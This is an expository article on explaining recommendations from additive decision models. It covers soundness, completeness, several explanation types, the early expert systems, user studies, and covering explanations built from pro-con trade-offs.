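# How decision-support systems explain their recommendations: soundness, completeness and the user's preferences

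## What does it mean to explain a recommendation?

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person to choose. It takes in facts about the options, and often something about what the person wants, and it recommends one option, ranks them all or sorts them into classes. A doctor might consult one about a drug dose, or a bank employee about a loan. The *decision maker* is the person who receives the recommendation, makes the choice and is responsible for it. Some choices affect someone else, the *decision subject*, such as a loan applicant, who may never see the program. Either of them may ask why the system recommended what it did, and an explanation is an answer to that question. A good explanation should be sound, meaning that nothing in it is false, and complete, meaning that it covers everything it should. Both properties have drawbacks. For example, a complete explanation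 may be too long to follow.

Specialists in multi-criteria decision aiding, the field that builds formal models for such choices, describe a choice by its *alternatives*, the options being compared, and its *criteria*, the features they are compared on. Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, a talk to that field, gives the example of a few hotels. One has four stars, no restaurant, a 35-minute commute and a price of $120. Another has two stars, a restaurant, a 20-minute commute and a price of $50. The second hotel is better on three of the four criteria, yet a traveller who cares enough about comfort may still want the first, and no further fact about the hotels will settle the choice. Ouerdane concludes that preferences have no ground truth for a system to discover. People build their preferences as they compare and discuss,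 so explaining a recommendation partly means bringing together the system's and the user's points of view, either of which may be wrong.

The word "why" also covers several different questions. An earlier thesis, *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions* (Ouerdane, 2022), presents an invented conversation between a watch seller and a customer who likes small watches, steel, white, a fashionable style and a low price. The seller recommends a big white leather watch in a fashionable style for 300 euros, explaining that it comes top on price, colour and style, which are most of the criteria. This is true, but it omits the size and the leather, the two points on which the customer wanted something else. The customer then asks why this watch beats a particular rival on price, and learns that the rival costs 20 euros more. But the customer may not want the guarantee that the prices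 include. Without it the gap is 5 euros, which the customer thinks too little to matter. The customer also decides that a classical style would be handier for daily wear, and the seller now recommends the rival. The invented dialogue is not evidence of how customers behave, but it illustrates how a customer can use an explanation to correct the seller's assumptions and revise a preference.

### The additive value model

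Much of the formal work on explaining recommendations starts from one simple model of preference. The *additive value model* scores an alternative by adding up its value on each criterion:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of alternative x on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the system prefers the alternative with the higher total. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987), a thesis proposal on how a program might explain such scores, sets the worst level on each criterion to 0 and the best to 1, and makes the weights add up to 1. The model makes the strong assumption that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the levels of the others. A traveller violates this assumption if they would pay more for a short commute when the hotel has no restaurant, because they would then have to make another journey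 for dinner. Klein defends the additive form on the grounds that it is standard among practitioners and that its assumptions can at least be stated and checked with the decision maker.

Printing the sum would not necessarily explain the recommendation, even though nothing in the model is hidden and an auditor with the weights and values could rebuild every total.

One problem is that the units of value are arbitrary, because somebody had to decide which price counts as zero and how large a step counts as one. If we add 10 to every hotel's value for price, all the totals rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If we double the price scale and halve its weight, even the totals stay the same. A reader learns almost nothing from a hotel's score of 0.7 on price, as Ouerdane points out, since only comparisons between alternatives carry meaning. Weights are just as hard to interpret.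 On Klein's scale, a weight measures how much it matters to go from the worst level of a criterion to the best, so a weight of 0.3 on price means something different when prices run from $40 to $160 than when they run from $40 to $60.

The other problem is that the model totals each alternative and then compares the totals, whereas people tend to compare alternatives directly, criterion by criterion. Klein had some evidence for this from computer operators, who explained what they would do when storage space for a mainframe's print queue was running out. Asked why waiting was better than installing a new printer, one operator laughed and answered "cost!". The same operator preferred copying the data to tape over waiting, because tape was quick. Klein observed that both cost and speed influenced these choices, but each time the operator mentioned only the one that distinguished the two options.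 These were preliminary conversations in a single trade, but it seems unlikely that the operator would have explained either choice by comparing weighted sums.

### Four explanations of one recommendation

A small example from Ouerdane's talk illustrates the alternatives to plain arithmetic. Two options, s1 and s2, each have some of seven items, and each item has a weight. An option's score is the sum of its items' weights.

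| Item | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 128 | 126 | 77 | 59 | 52 | 41 | 37 |
| s1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s2 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The system recommends s1. A criterion is a *pro* if the recommended alternative does better on it than its rival, and a *con* if it does worse. So c, e, f and g are pros and a is the only con. Criteria b and d are neutral, because neither alternative has b and both have d.

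The most direct explanation is the full calculation. Option s1 scores 77 + 59 + 52 + 41 + 37 = 266 (Ouerdane's slide misprints this as 276) and s2 scores 128 + 59 = 187. Both options include d, so we can remove it and compare the pros, which total 207, with the con, which weighs 128. Anyone can check the addition, but it is harder to check whether 128 is the right weight for a, and a real disagreement would probably be about that weight.

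A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result. If s2 had also had b, it would have scored 313 and the system would have recommended it. No other change to a single item would have changed the recommendation. Adding c to s2 brings it to 264, two points short, and removing c from s1 still leaves it ahead by 189 to 187. This explanation is useful to somebody who wants s2 to win next time, such as the person who designed it. But it is a rather odd account of why s1 won, because it concerns an item that neither option has, and a reader would learn nothing from it about c, e, f or g.

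A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the result whatever the other inputs are. (Logicians also call it a prime-implicant or abductive explanation.) The inputs here are the standing of each item as pro, con or neutral. With b and d neutral, the pros c, e and f are enough. They weigh 170, and even if g became a con alongside a, the cons would weigh only 165. Item g could not replace f, because c, e and g weigh 166 while a and f weigh 169. Ouerdane gives a second sufficient reason for the same recommendation: with b neutral and all four pros in place, s1 would win by 207 to 187 even if d counted against it. Both are correct, so someone must choose which one to show. Either way, the decision maker gets a guarantee about situations that did not arise and has to trust it without seeing the weights.

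The last of the four is a *step-by-step argument*, which breaks the comparison into smaller ones that a person can judge separately. Items c and d together beat a (136 to 128), and items e, f and g together beat d (130 to 59). Package s2 has a and d. Replacing d with e, f and g improves it, and then replacing a with c and d improves it again and produces s1. The argument does not need to mention any weights. The decision maker only has to consider whether c and d are worth more than a, and whether e, f and g are worth more than d. Some people will reject the first of these claims, since only eight points separate the two sides, but they will have found exactly where they disagree with the model.

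Ouerdane favours this form, arguing that an explanation for an important decision should leave the reasoning open to challenge and use the same kind of statement the decision maker uses to express preferences, which rules out weights. This argument rests on design principles, not tests with readers. The form is somewhat arbitrary too, because one could equally reach the same conclusion by arguing that d, e, f and g beat a, and that c beats d, as the same talk shows. With seven items a person can find such steps by hand, but larger comparisons need an algorithm.

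### Where the problem came from

Programmers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they built expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules from human specialists. The first explanations replayed the rules. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, might ask whether a patient's defences were weakened. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule that used the answer, and by typing WHY again saw the next rule up the chain. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), tried to teach students with these traces and found them inadequate. For example, one rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. A trace could show that MYCIN applied the rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981),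 compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. Swartout's remedy, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have one program write another. The first program used medical facts and general principles of treatment to write an adviser on the heart drug digitalis, and it recorded how it derived each step. An older version of the adviser could report only that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because of high calcium. XPLAIN could add that the dose was reduced because high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Swartout had added justification to the trace, but *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the decades since, cites several critics who think AI systems still offer too little of it.

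Advice from decision theory raised a different difficulty because it rests on a calculation. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, worked with decision trees, which set out the possible outcomes of each treatment with a probability and a utility, or degree of desirability, for each. The best treatment has the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Their program compared two branches of the tree, picked the most significant differences in structure or corresponding numbers that made one better, and described them in English without formulas, probabilities or utilities. They thought that clinicians might find this more persuasive. Klein, who knew the group's earlier work and was designing for the additive value model, wanted to show more of the model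 so that a decision maker who found an explanation unconvincing could correct the weights. Klein's proposed program would answer WHY with a general case for the recommendation, and WHY NOT with a comparison to a rival that the decision maker had in mind. Klein and Shortliffe later published *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1995) in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Klein's procedure for answering WHY can be applied to Ouerdane's example. The program first checks whether the recommended alternative is at least as good as its rival on every criterion, and if so, it simply reports that. Otherwise it calculates the difference between the two weighted values for each criterion and discards every criterion that does not favour the recommendation. It then selects from the remaining criteria, largest difference first, until those selected together outweigh everything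 on the other side. For s1 and s2 it would stop after two items, since c and e together weigh 129, one more than a. The decision maker would read that s1 is better mainly because of c and e. The sufficient reason also needed f because it had to hold even if g counted against s1, whereas Klein's pair only has to outweigh the actual con. The answer is pleasantly short, but it leaves out a, which is the heaviest item on the list and one that s1 lacks. The decision maker would learn this only by then typing WHY NOT.

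## What do soundness and completeness mean, and do users need both?

Klein's short answer, that s1 is better mainly because of c and e, contains nothing false but omits the only con. Researchers sometimes call such an answer sound but incomplete. They also use these words in several other ways, and an explanation can pass one test of completeness while failing another.

### The logician's meaning

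The terms soundness and completeness come from formal logic, where a system of deduction is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. Ouerdane applies them to methods for explaining recommendations. A method has *logical soundness* if it explains only conclusions that follow from the preference model and the *preference information*, meaning the comparisons or judgements that the decision maker has stated. It has *logical completeness* if it can explain all such conclusions.

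Either property can hold without the other. For example, a method might use only *preference swaps*, comparisons in which a gain on one criterion outweighs a loss on another, all else being equal. To explain why one option beats another, the method must match every con with a different pro that outweighs it. Whenever it succeeds, the recommended option has the higher total, so the method is logically sound. But it is incomplete, because it can't explain why s1 beats s2, even though that conclusion follows from the weights. The only con, a, weighs 128, and the heaviest pro, c, weighs only 77.

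A method could support an option by naming the heaviest item that the option has and its rival lacks. It can explain every true conclusion, because an option with a higher total must have at least one item that its rival lacks. But it can also support the false conclusion that s2 is better than s1, by naming a, and that case would look better than the one for s1. A salesperson could use this method to recommend almost any option. Unsoundness seems worse than incompleteness for a decision maker, who will at least notice when an explanation is missing.

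### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, applied the logicians' terms to individual explanations. An explanation has *descriptive soundness* to the extent that what it says about the underlying system is true ("nothing but the truth"), and *descriptive completeness* to the extent that it covers all of the system's reasoning ("the whole truth"). Designers reduce soundness when they explain a system as if it used a simpler model, for instance by presenting a weighted sum as a handful of rules. They reduce completeness when they describe only part of the reasoning, as Klein's short answer does.

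An explanation can also cover everything and be wrong. Suppose the decision maker reads that s1 has five of the seven items, s2 has two, and the system recommends whichever option has more. This accounts for every item and gives the right result, but the system adds weights rather than counting items. If s2 acquired b, the explanation would give the wrong result, because s1 would still have more items, five to three, while the system would switch to s2.

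An explanation's logical and descriptive properties are largely independent. The step-by-step argument for s1 never mentions a weight, so it describes almost none of the system, yet anyone who accepts its two comparisons must accept its conclusion. Ouerdane's slides use "complete explanation" for one that amounts to a proof, which is close to the opposite of a full description.

### Two other kinds of completeness

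A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Some designers of these methods require "completeness", meaning that the scores must add up to the change in the output between a reference case and the actual one. If s2 is the reference case and s1 is the actual one, the total rises by 79. Items c, e, f and g contribute 77, 52, 41 and 37, and the loss of a contributes −128, so the scores add up to 79.

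This requirement is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it guarantees neither descriptive property. Dividing the 79 equally among the seven items would give each a score of about 11.3, and these scores would add up but be meaningless. Even well-chosen scores can omit something important. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, list what common types of explanation leave unstated, including interactions between features in the case of feature attribution. For example, a traveller may value a short commute more when the hotel has no restaurant. An attribution could give the commute and the restaurant separate scores that add up correctly, without showing that the value of the commute depends on the restaurant.

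Decision theorists also use "complete" to describe a preference relation that, for every pair of alternatives, either ranks one above the other or treats them as tied. An additive value model always produces a complete relation, because any two totals can be compared. A decision maker who has stated only three comparisons has not supplied a complete relation. A cautious system might then accept only *necessary preferences*, those that hold in every model of the assumed kind that is consistent with those comparisons, and leave many pairs undecided. Its preference relation would be incomplete, but its explanation method could still be logically complete, provided that it could explain every necessary preference.

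### Sound with respect to what?

An explanation can be descriptively sound, meaning true of the system, even when the system is wrong. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a self-driving car that drives at 50 km/h where the limit is 20, because dirt on the camera has made the software misread the sign. The explanation "The car was keeping to a limit of 50" accurately describes what the software did, although the real limit was 20. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, make the same point about learned models. If a model picks up a spurious pattern, an explanation that describes the model accurately will be wrong about the task.

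Advice on a choice can also be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose a system recommends the $50 hotel and gives price as the reason. The explanation could be wrong about how much weight the system gives price, how much the traveller cares about price, or whether the room really costs $50. A programmer can inspect the system's weights, and a phone call to the hotel can confirm the room's price. The traveller's preferences are harder to check. If Ouerdane is right that preferences have no ground truth, there may be no fact for the explanation to match. The best available standard is probably what the traveller has said and would still accept after thinking it over.

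A faithful explanation of a bad model is therefore sound only with respect to the model. It is still useful, because a traveller who learns that price determined the recommendation can object that it shouldn't have. An explanation that gave a more sensible reason instead would hide the mistake.

Jacovi and colleagues take a less strict view of faithfulness, which they consider useful but not necessary. They think an explanation succeeds if it gives the person a *mental model*, an internal picture of how the system works, that further observations don't contradict. They point out that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness, and they doubt that an explanation of an AI system can be both fully faithful and readable. This is reasonable, but the false claim that the system counts items would pass their test until somebody tried s2 with b. They say society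 or regulators should settle how hard one must look for contradictions. A decision maker who sees only a few recommendations has little chance to find one.

### An experiment with a music recommender

Some of the first evidence on whether people benefit from sound and complete explanations concerned mental models. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio station to personalise over five days. Half of them were taught for an extra 15 minutes how the recommender worked. That group understood it better both at the start and at the end, and the participants whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the radio playing to their satisfaction. (In that paper, "soundness" refers to the accuracy of the user's mental model, not of an explanation.) However, a human tutor gave the explanations, whereas commercial recommenders usually offered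 a sentence at most.

The 2013 study tested how sound and how complete a written explanation had to be. Each participant named five artists for an imagined playlist. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, then picked 20 other artists that those listeners played. It chose among 500 songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of songs, a method called "bagging". The playlist consisted of the eight songs that the trees most confidently predicted the participant would like.

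Participants listened to the songs with paper explanations beside them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Everyone had a list of the features the recommender could use. The researchers varied soundness by changing how they explained the choice of song. The most sound version showed a sample of the real trees, the middle one showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a "stump" that tested one feature. They varied completeness by adding or removing other kinds of information.

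| Soundness | Completeness | Choice of song explained by | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One derived tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the group with the most sound and most complete explanations (the high-high group) to be overwhelmed by detail, and the medium group to do best. Instead, participants in the high-high group had three of the four highest scores for understanding, which the researchers calculated from the correct and incorrect things that participants said or wrote. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Only people in the high-high group correctly described how the system selected songs.

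Completeness seemed to improve participants' understanding of the recommender more than soundness did. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and 4.6 features that it did not use, compared with 6.3. The flow chart was particularly helpful to those who consulted it. The confidence score was not, and only two people mentioned it. High soundness made almost no difference to the features people named, but people with the most sound explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others. They also looked at the flow chart about half as often as the low-soundness group, apparently because the trees took up their attention.

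But low soundness also reduced trust. The three lowest trust scores all came from the group that saw the stump. One of them complained about the constant appeals to loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". These participants correctly judged their explanations unsound, but they also wrongly judged them incomplete. People in general didn't separate the two qualities, and their ratings for accuracy and coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. This is a reason for caution about questionnaires that treat the two as distinct. *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025), for example, had people rate soundness and completeness separately for language models' explanations of tax-refund cases. Such ratings record impressions, and a reader without access to the system can't know what an explanation has left out.

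Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers should reduce soundness first when users find full explanations too much effort. The study is too small to support that advice. Its 17 participants were split into groups of four or five, so one unusually attentive person could shift a group's average. No group received explanations that were low in both soundness and completeness, so the design can't cleanly separate their effects. The high-completeness explanations also combined a flow chart, a confidence score and a longer list of listeners, and the benefit may have come mostly from the flow chart.

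The soundness results are also hard to interpret because the truthful explanations were more complicated. A page of trees is harder to read than a single test of loudness, so the extra confusion may have come from the length rather than the truthfulness. The sheet with the real trees also showed only four of the 100, so even the most sound explanation of the song choice was far from complete.

### Be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm

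Two years later, members of the same group turned these findings into rules for designers. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) recommended explanations that are sound, complete and not overwhelming. They were stricter about soundness than they had been in 2013. They argued that explanations should be as sound as practically possible because people distrust unsound ones and so stop reading them.

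The three rules conflict. If a model uses 10,000 features, a designer can list them all and overwhelm the reader, or list ten and give up completeness. The group preferred to choose a model simple enough to explain truthfully and in full, which moves the trade-off from the explanation to the model. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball by the words they contained, and it started with only ten words so that users could see them all. In the version without explanations, which also used ten words, participants' finished classifiers scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the score rose to 0.94.

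They tested the prototype on 77 people, who had half an hour to improve its sorting. Forty saw explanations and could adjust the importance of individual words, while the other 37 could only label messages. On a test of how the system worked, the group with explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24 and the other group 10.4. This is encouraging for explanations in general, but the study compared explanations with none, so it provides little evidence about soundness or completeness. The test also favoured the first group somewhat, because its members could see a chart of important words while they answered. Even so, they didn't take in everything the explanations showed. The explanation beside each message showed that the system also took account of how many messages each folder held, but the people who saw it averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on the questions about folder size, and most got none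 right.

A later team at the same university, including Margaret Burnett from the original group, found similar limits. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) showed 124 people a program playing a simple strategy game. Each person saw maps of what the program was attending to, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only people who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither, which supports the case for completeness. But using both took disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations people who saw both predicted the program's next move worse than everyone else.

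### Soundness tested on its own

The 2013 study left open whether truthfulness matters when complexity is no longer a factor. In 2026, Baer and colleagues tested this by showing 200 participants a series of wavy lines and asking them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. A line belonged to A if it had a peak in a certain stretch, and to B if it had a valley there. The stretch moved from line to line, and random peaks and valleys elsewhere made it impossible to spot by eye, but a coloured heatmap marked it.

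For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch of the line. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. The heatmap looked the same in every group, so this time the less sound explanations were no simpler. The researchers generated the lines and the answers themselves instead of using an actual AI, so they knew exactly how sound each explanation was. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the answers for 20 more without it.

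| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Performance clearly drops between full soundness and 70% soundness, but the drop at 85% could be due to chance. Performance doesn't fall further between 70% and 55% soundness, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. It might also be a floor effect, because people who are already close to the 50% they would get by guessing can't do much worse.

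Baer and colleagues also show that soundness alone is often not enough. The perfect heatmap showed people where to look, but not that they should look for a peak or a valley, so it was fully sound but quite incomplete. Of the 51 people who had it, 23 predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could state the rule afterwards. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. A more complete explanation would presumably have helped, but the study did not test one.

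Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the music study, by contrast, people distrusted the one-feature stump, probably because they knew something about music and found it implausible that loudness could explain everything. Nobody had such knowledge of the abstract lines. If that is right, unsound explanations are most dangerous to people outside their area of expertise, though neither study tested this directly.

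The experiment was limited to artificial lines and a simple rule. It also measured whether people could predict a system, not whether they would make better decisions with its help. Still, it is much better evidence on soundness than the 2013 study, and it casts doubt on the earlier advice to sacrifice soundness first.

### What readers do with the gaps

A sound but incomplete explanation can leave readers with false beliefs, because they may fill the gaps with their own guesses. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people faithful explanations of two simple models, using four types of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals. Participants judged some statements that the explanation supported and others on which it gave no information. They were worse at recognising the second kind, often mistaking their own guesses for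 information from the explanation. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who didn't.

People understood feature importance explanations better than counterfactual ones, but they also over-interpreted them more. Counterfactuals can mislead too. A reader who learns that s2 would have won if it had also had b could easily conclude that the system gives b the most weight, when it gives a more.

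Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychology to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that people understand behaviour through a small set of ideas, such as what an agent believed, what caused the belief and what would have happened otherwise. When an explanation omits one of these, people tend to supply it themselves and may get it wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each omits at least one of these ideas.

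Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that a list of everything an explanation does not cover would be far too long, and proposed pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack, and a feature attribution gives cholesterol the highest score. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual explanation adds that the smallest change that would alter the prediction is lower blood pressure together with more exercise. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects. The idea is sensible, but they had not yet tested it with users.

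More information always takes more effort to read, and some people dislike it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one participant described an explanation as "complete information overload", and others preferred guidance to seeing everything at once. Some felt more confident after a short, assured explanation even though they didn't fully understand the system's logic. That confidence is a poor reason to give short explanations to decision makers who have to answer for their choices.

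However, people don't always prefer the shortest explanation. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes a study in which participants chose between two explanations for a successful loan applicant. One said that a request for $65,000 would still have succeeded. The other added the reason, a fair credit score. According to the paper, people prefer the version with the reason. That version is only one clause longer, so the result hardly shows that people want a complete explanation, and they may prefer an explanation without understanding it.

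Designers can try to satisfy everyone by giving a short answer first and the rest of the explanation on request. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends such layers, and Kulesza and colleagues suggested in 2013 that users might start with the reasons for one song and move on to the general process if they wanted it. Every layer would need to be sound, and the short answer would need to include any serious con, since many readers will go no further. In the music study, the low-soundness group consulted the flow chart more than the people absorbed in the trees did, but still only 1.4 times each on average, even though the sheet lay in front of them and a researcher asked questions after every song.

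## How can a system explain that one option beats another when it knows the user's weights?

When a system knows the decision maker's weights, it can calculate which of two options scores higher under the additive value model. Neither the full calculation nor a short list of pros clearly shows how the pros make up for the cons, although some people consider such a recommendation self-evident, as Ouerdane notes in *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*.

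In *Explication de recommandations issues d'un modèle additif*, Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues (2023) outlined a way to show that one option beats another, and they published a full account in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2026. Their *covering explanation* splits the comparison into small trade-offs, in each of which some of the pros weigh at least as much as some of the cons. The trade-offs must include every con, and no criterion can appear in more than one of them. An earlier form of the idea, as Ouerdane and several co-authors point out, is Benjamin Franklin's advice to Joseph Priestley to list pros and cons in two columns and cross out groups of equal weight. A covering explanation is less demanding because the pros in a group can weigh more than the cons.

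### Two candidates

Ouerdane illustrates the method with two candidates, x and y, who have grades in seven subjects. The last column shows x's grade minus y's, multiplied by the subject's weight.

| Subject | Weight | x | y | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Anatomy | 8 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| B: Biology | 7 | 89 | 71 | +126 |
| C: Chemistry | 7 | 74 | 84 | −70 |
| D: Diagnosis | 6 | 81 | 91 | −60 |
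| E: Epidemiology | 6 | 68 | 77 | −54 |
| F: Forensic pathology | 5 | 84 | 76 | +40 |
| G: Genetics | 6 | 79 | 73 | +36 |

The pros total 202 and the cons 184, so x wins by a narrow 18 points, or 0.4 of a mark on the weighted average.

Preference swaps alone can't explain this result, because each of the three cons would need its own pro and only biology outweighs even one con. Forensic pathology and genetics are worth 40 and 36, and the smallest con is worth 54. Letting one pro answer several cons isn't enough on its own, because biology would have to outweigh all three cons together, and it doesn't. Letting several pros combine against one con isn't enough either, because with three pros and three cons, each con would still get only one pro.

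A mixture of the two succeeds. The higher grade in biology more than makes up for the lower grades in diagnosis and epidemiology (126 to 114), and the higher grades in forensic pathology and genetics more than make up for the lower grade in chemistry (76 to 70).

### Which trade-offs are simple enough?

A *(p, q) trade-off* contains at most p pros and at most q cons. It is true in the model if the weighted differences of its pros add up to at least as much as those of its cons. The designer limits how complicated each step can be by choosing which values of p and q to allow. Ouerdane rates the effort each type demands as follows (the examples are all true of the two candidates).

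| Type | Example | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pros only | x is better at genetics | None |
| One-to-one (a preference swap) | B outweighs C | Light |
| One-to-many | B outweighs D and E | Moderate |
| Many-to-one | F and G outweigh C | Moderate |
| Two-to-two | B and G outweigh C and D | High |

Besides being brief, the first four types are as simple as possible, because a trade-off with only one criterion on one side can't be split into smaller trade-offs between pros and cons. One-to-one trade-offs have the longest history. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), which dealt with partly known weights, adapted them from "even swaps", a method in which the decision maker works out exactly how much of a gain on one criterion would compensate for a loss on another. One-to-one trade-offs are easier to judge because the decision maker only has to decide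 whether a given gain is worth a given loss.

The effort ratings are plausible, but they are based on counts of criteria rather than observations of readers. An economic model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) gives them only partial support. It assumes that people find it hard to add up advantages and disadvantages across features, and it implies that, for a fixed difference in value, two options are easier to compare when they are more alike. Each step of a covering explanation compares options that are more alike, because everything outside the trade-off is equal, but the difference in value between them is also smaller.

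We can roughly estimate the net effect by dividing the difference in value by the total size of the pros and cons. For the whole comparison of x and y, this is 18 divided by 386, or about 0.047. It is 0.050 for the first trade-off and 0.041 for the second, which suggests that the second trade-off is slightly harder to judge than the whole comparison. When the trade-offs use all the pros, at least one of them always scores no higher than the whole comparison. Any benefit would have to come from having fewer things to keep in mind at once, and measuring that benefit would take a study of readers.

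### Why the steps add up to a proof

Suppose the decision maker accepts both trade-offs. If we raise candidate y's biology grade from 71 to 89 and lower diagnosis to 81 and epidemiology to 68, we get an imaginary candidate who is better than y by the first trade-off. If we then raise forensic pathology to 84 and genetics to 79, and lower chemistry to 74, we get x, who is better than the imaginary candidate by the second trade-off. So x is better than y.

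The argument relies on two properties of the additive value model. One is that a trade-off holds whatever the other grades are, so we can apply the second trade-off to a candidate whose biology grade has already changed. The other is transitivity, which means that if x is better than the imaginary candidate, and the imaginary candidate is better than y, then x is better than y. The order of the steps does not matter, so the decision maker can start with whichever step looks more doubtful.

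Each pro must appear at most once. Suppose x and y had the same grades in forensic pathology and genetics. Then y would win by 184 to 126, but biology would still outweigh chemistry, diagnosis and epidemiology taken one at a time, and a list of these three true statements might look like a convincing case for x. The rule against overlaps prevents this double counting and makes the method logically sound.

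A decision maker who rejects a step in the proof has not necessarily refuted the recommendation, however. Suppose they think chemistry deserves a weight of 8, not 7. The difference in chemistry is then worth 80 points, and forensic pathology and genetics no longer outweigh it. No other grouping of the allowed types works either. Yet x still wins, by 202 to 194, so the recommendation would be correct but the method could not explain it. If a system dropped its recommendation whenever a step was rejected, it would sometimes drop a correct one. It should instead recalculate with the corrected weight.

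### Finding the trade-offs

If the designer allows only one-to-one trade-offs, finding an explanation is a matching problem, which computers can solve quickly. The system can sort the pros and cons by size and check that the largest pro outweighs the largest con, the second largest pro the second largest con, and so on.

The problem becomes much harder when a trade-off can contain two pros or two cons. Deciding whether a covering explanation exists is then *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed explanation quickly, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one quickly in every large case. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve a puzzle called numerical three-dimensional matching, which is known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether three lists of numbers can be divided into triples, with one number from each list, that all have the same total. This resembles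 choosing which two pros should go with which con.

Amoussou and colleagues therefore use integer programming, a standard technique for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. For each pair of a pro and a con, the program has one variable for whether they share a one-to-many trade-off and another for whether they share a many-to-one trade-off. Further variables mark the criterion that is alone on its side of a trade-off. The constraints require the trade-offs to include every con, not to overlap, and to be true in the model. The solver then looks for the explanation with the fewest trade-offs. In Ouerdane's experiments, which went up to 40 criteria, this took a fraction of a second, so the worst-case difficulty doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle at the scale of most decisions. Length may be a bigger obstacle, because an explanation made of one-to-one trade-offs needs a step for every con,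 and few people would read 20 steps.

More than one explanation can have the fewest steps. For the two candidates, another two-step explanation is that biology outweighs chemistry and epidemiology together (126 to 124), and forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh diagnosis (76 to 60). But the first step holds by only 2 points, so a decision maker could easily disagree with it, while the narrowest margin in the original explanation is 6. A sensible tie-breaker would be to choose the explanation whose weakest step has the largest margin.

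### How many recommendations can the method explain?

Allowing only simple steps makes the method incomplete, as *Step-wise Explanations for the Additive Model*, an earlier paper on the method, points out. Some true comparisons have no covering explanation of the allowed types. Amoussou and colleagues give an example that uses the item weights from the first section. An option with items b, f and g scores 204, and one with c, e and g scores 166. The pros are b (126) and f (41), and the cons are c (77) and e (52). Item b weighs slightly less than the two cons together (129), and f weighs less than either con. The only way to cover both cons is to say that b and f together outweigh c and e, which restates the original comparison.

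This comparison isn't especially close, since the difference of 38 points is larger than the one between the two candidates, both absolutely and relative to the pros and cons. So a recommendation isn't necessarily weak just because the system can't break it down.

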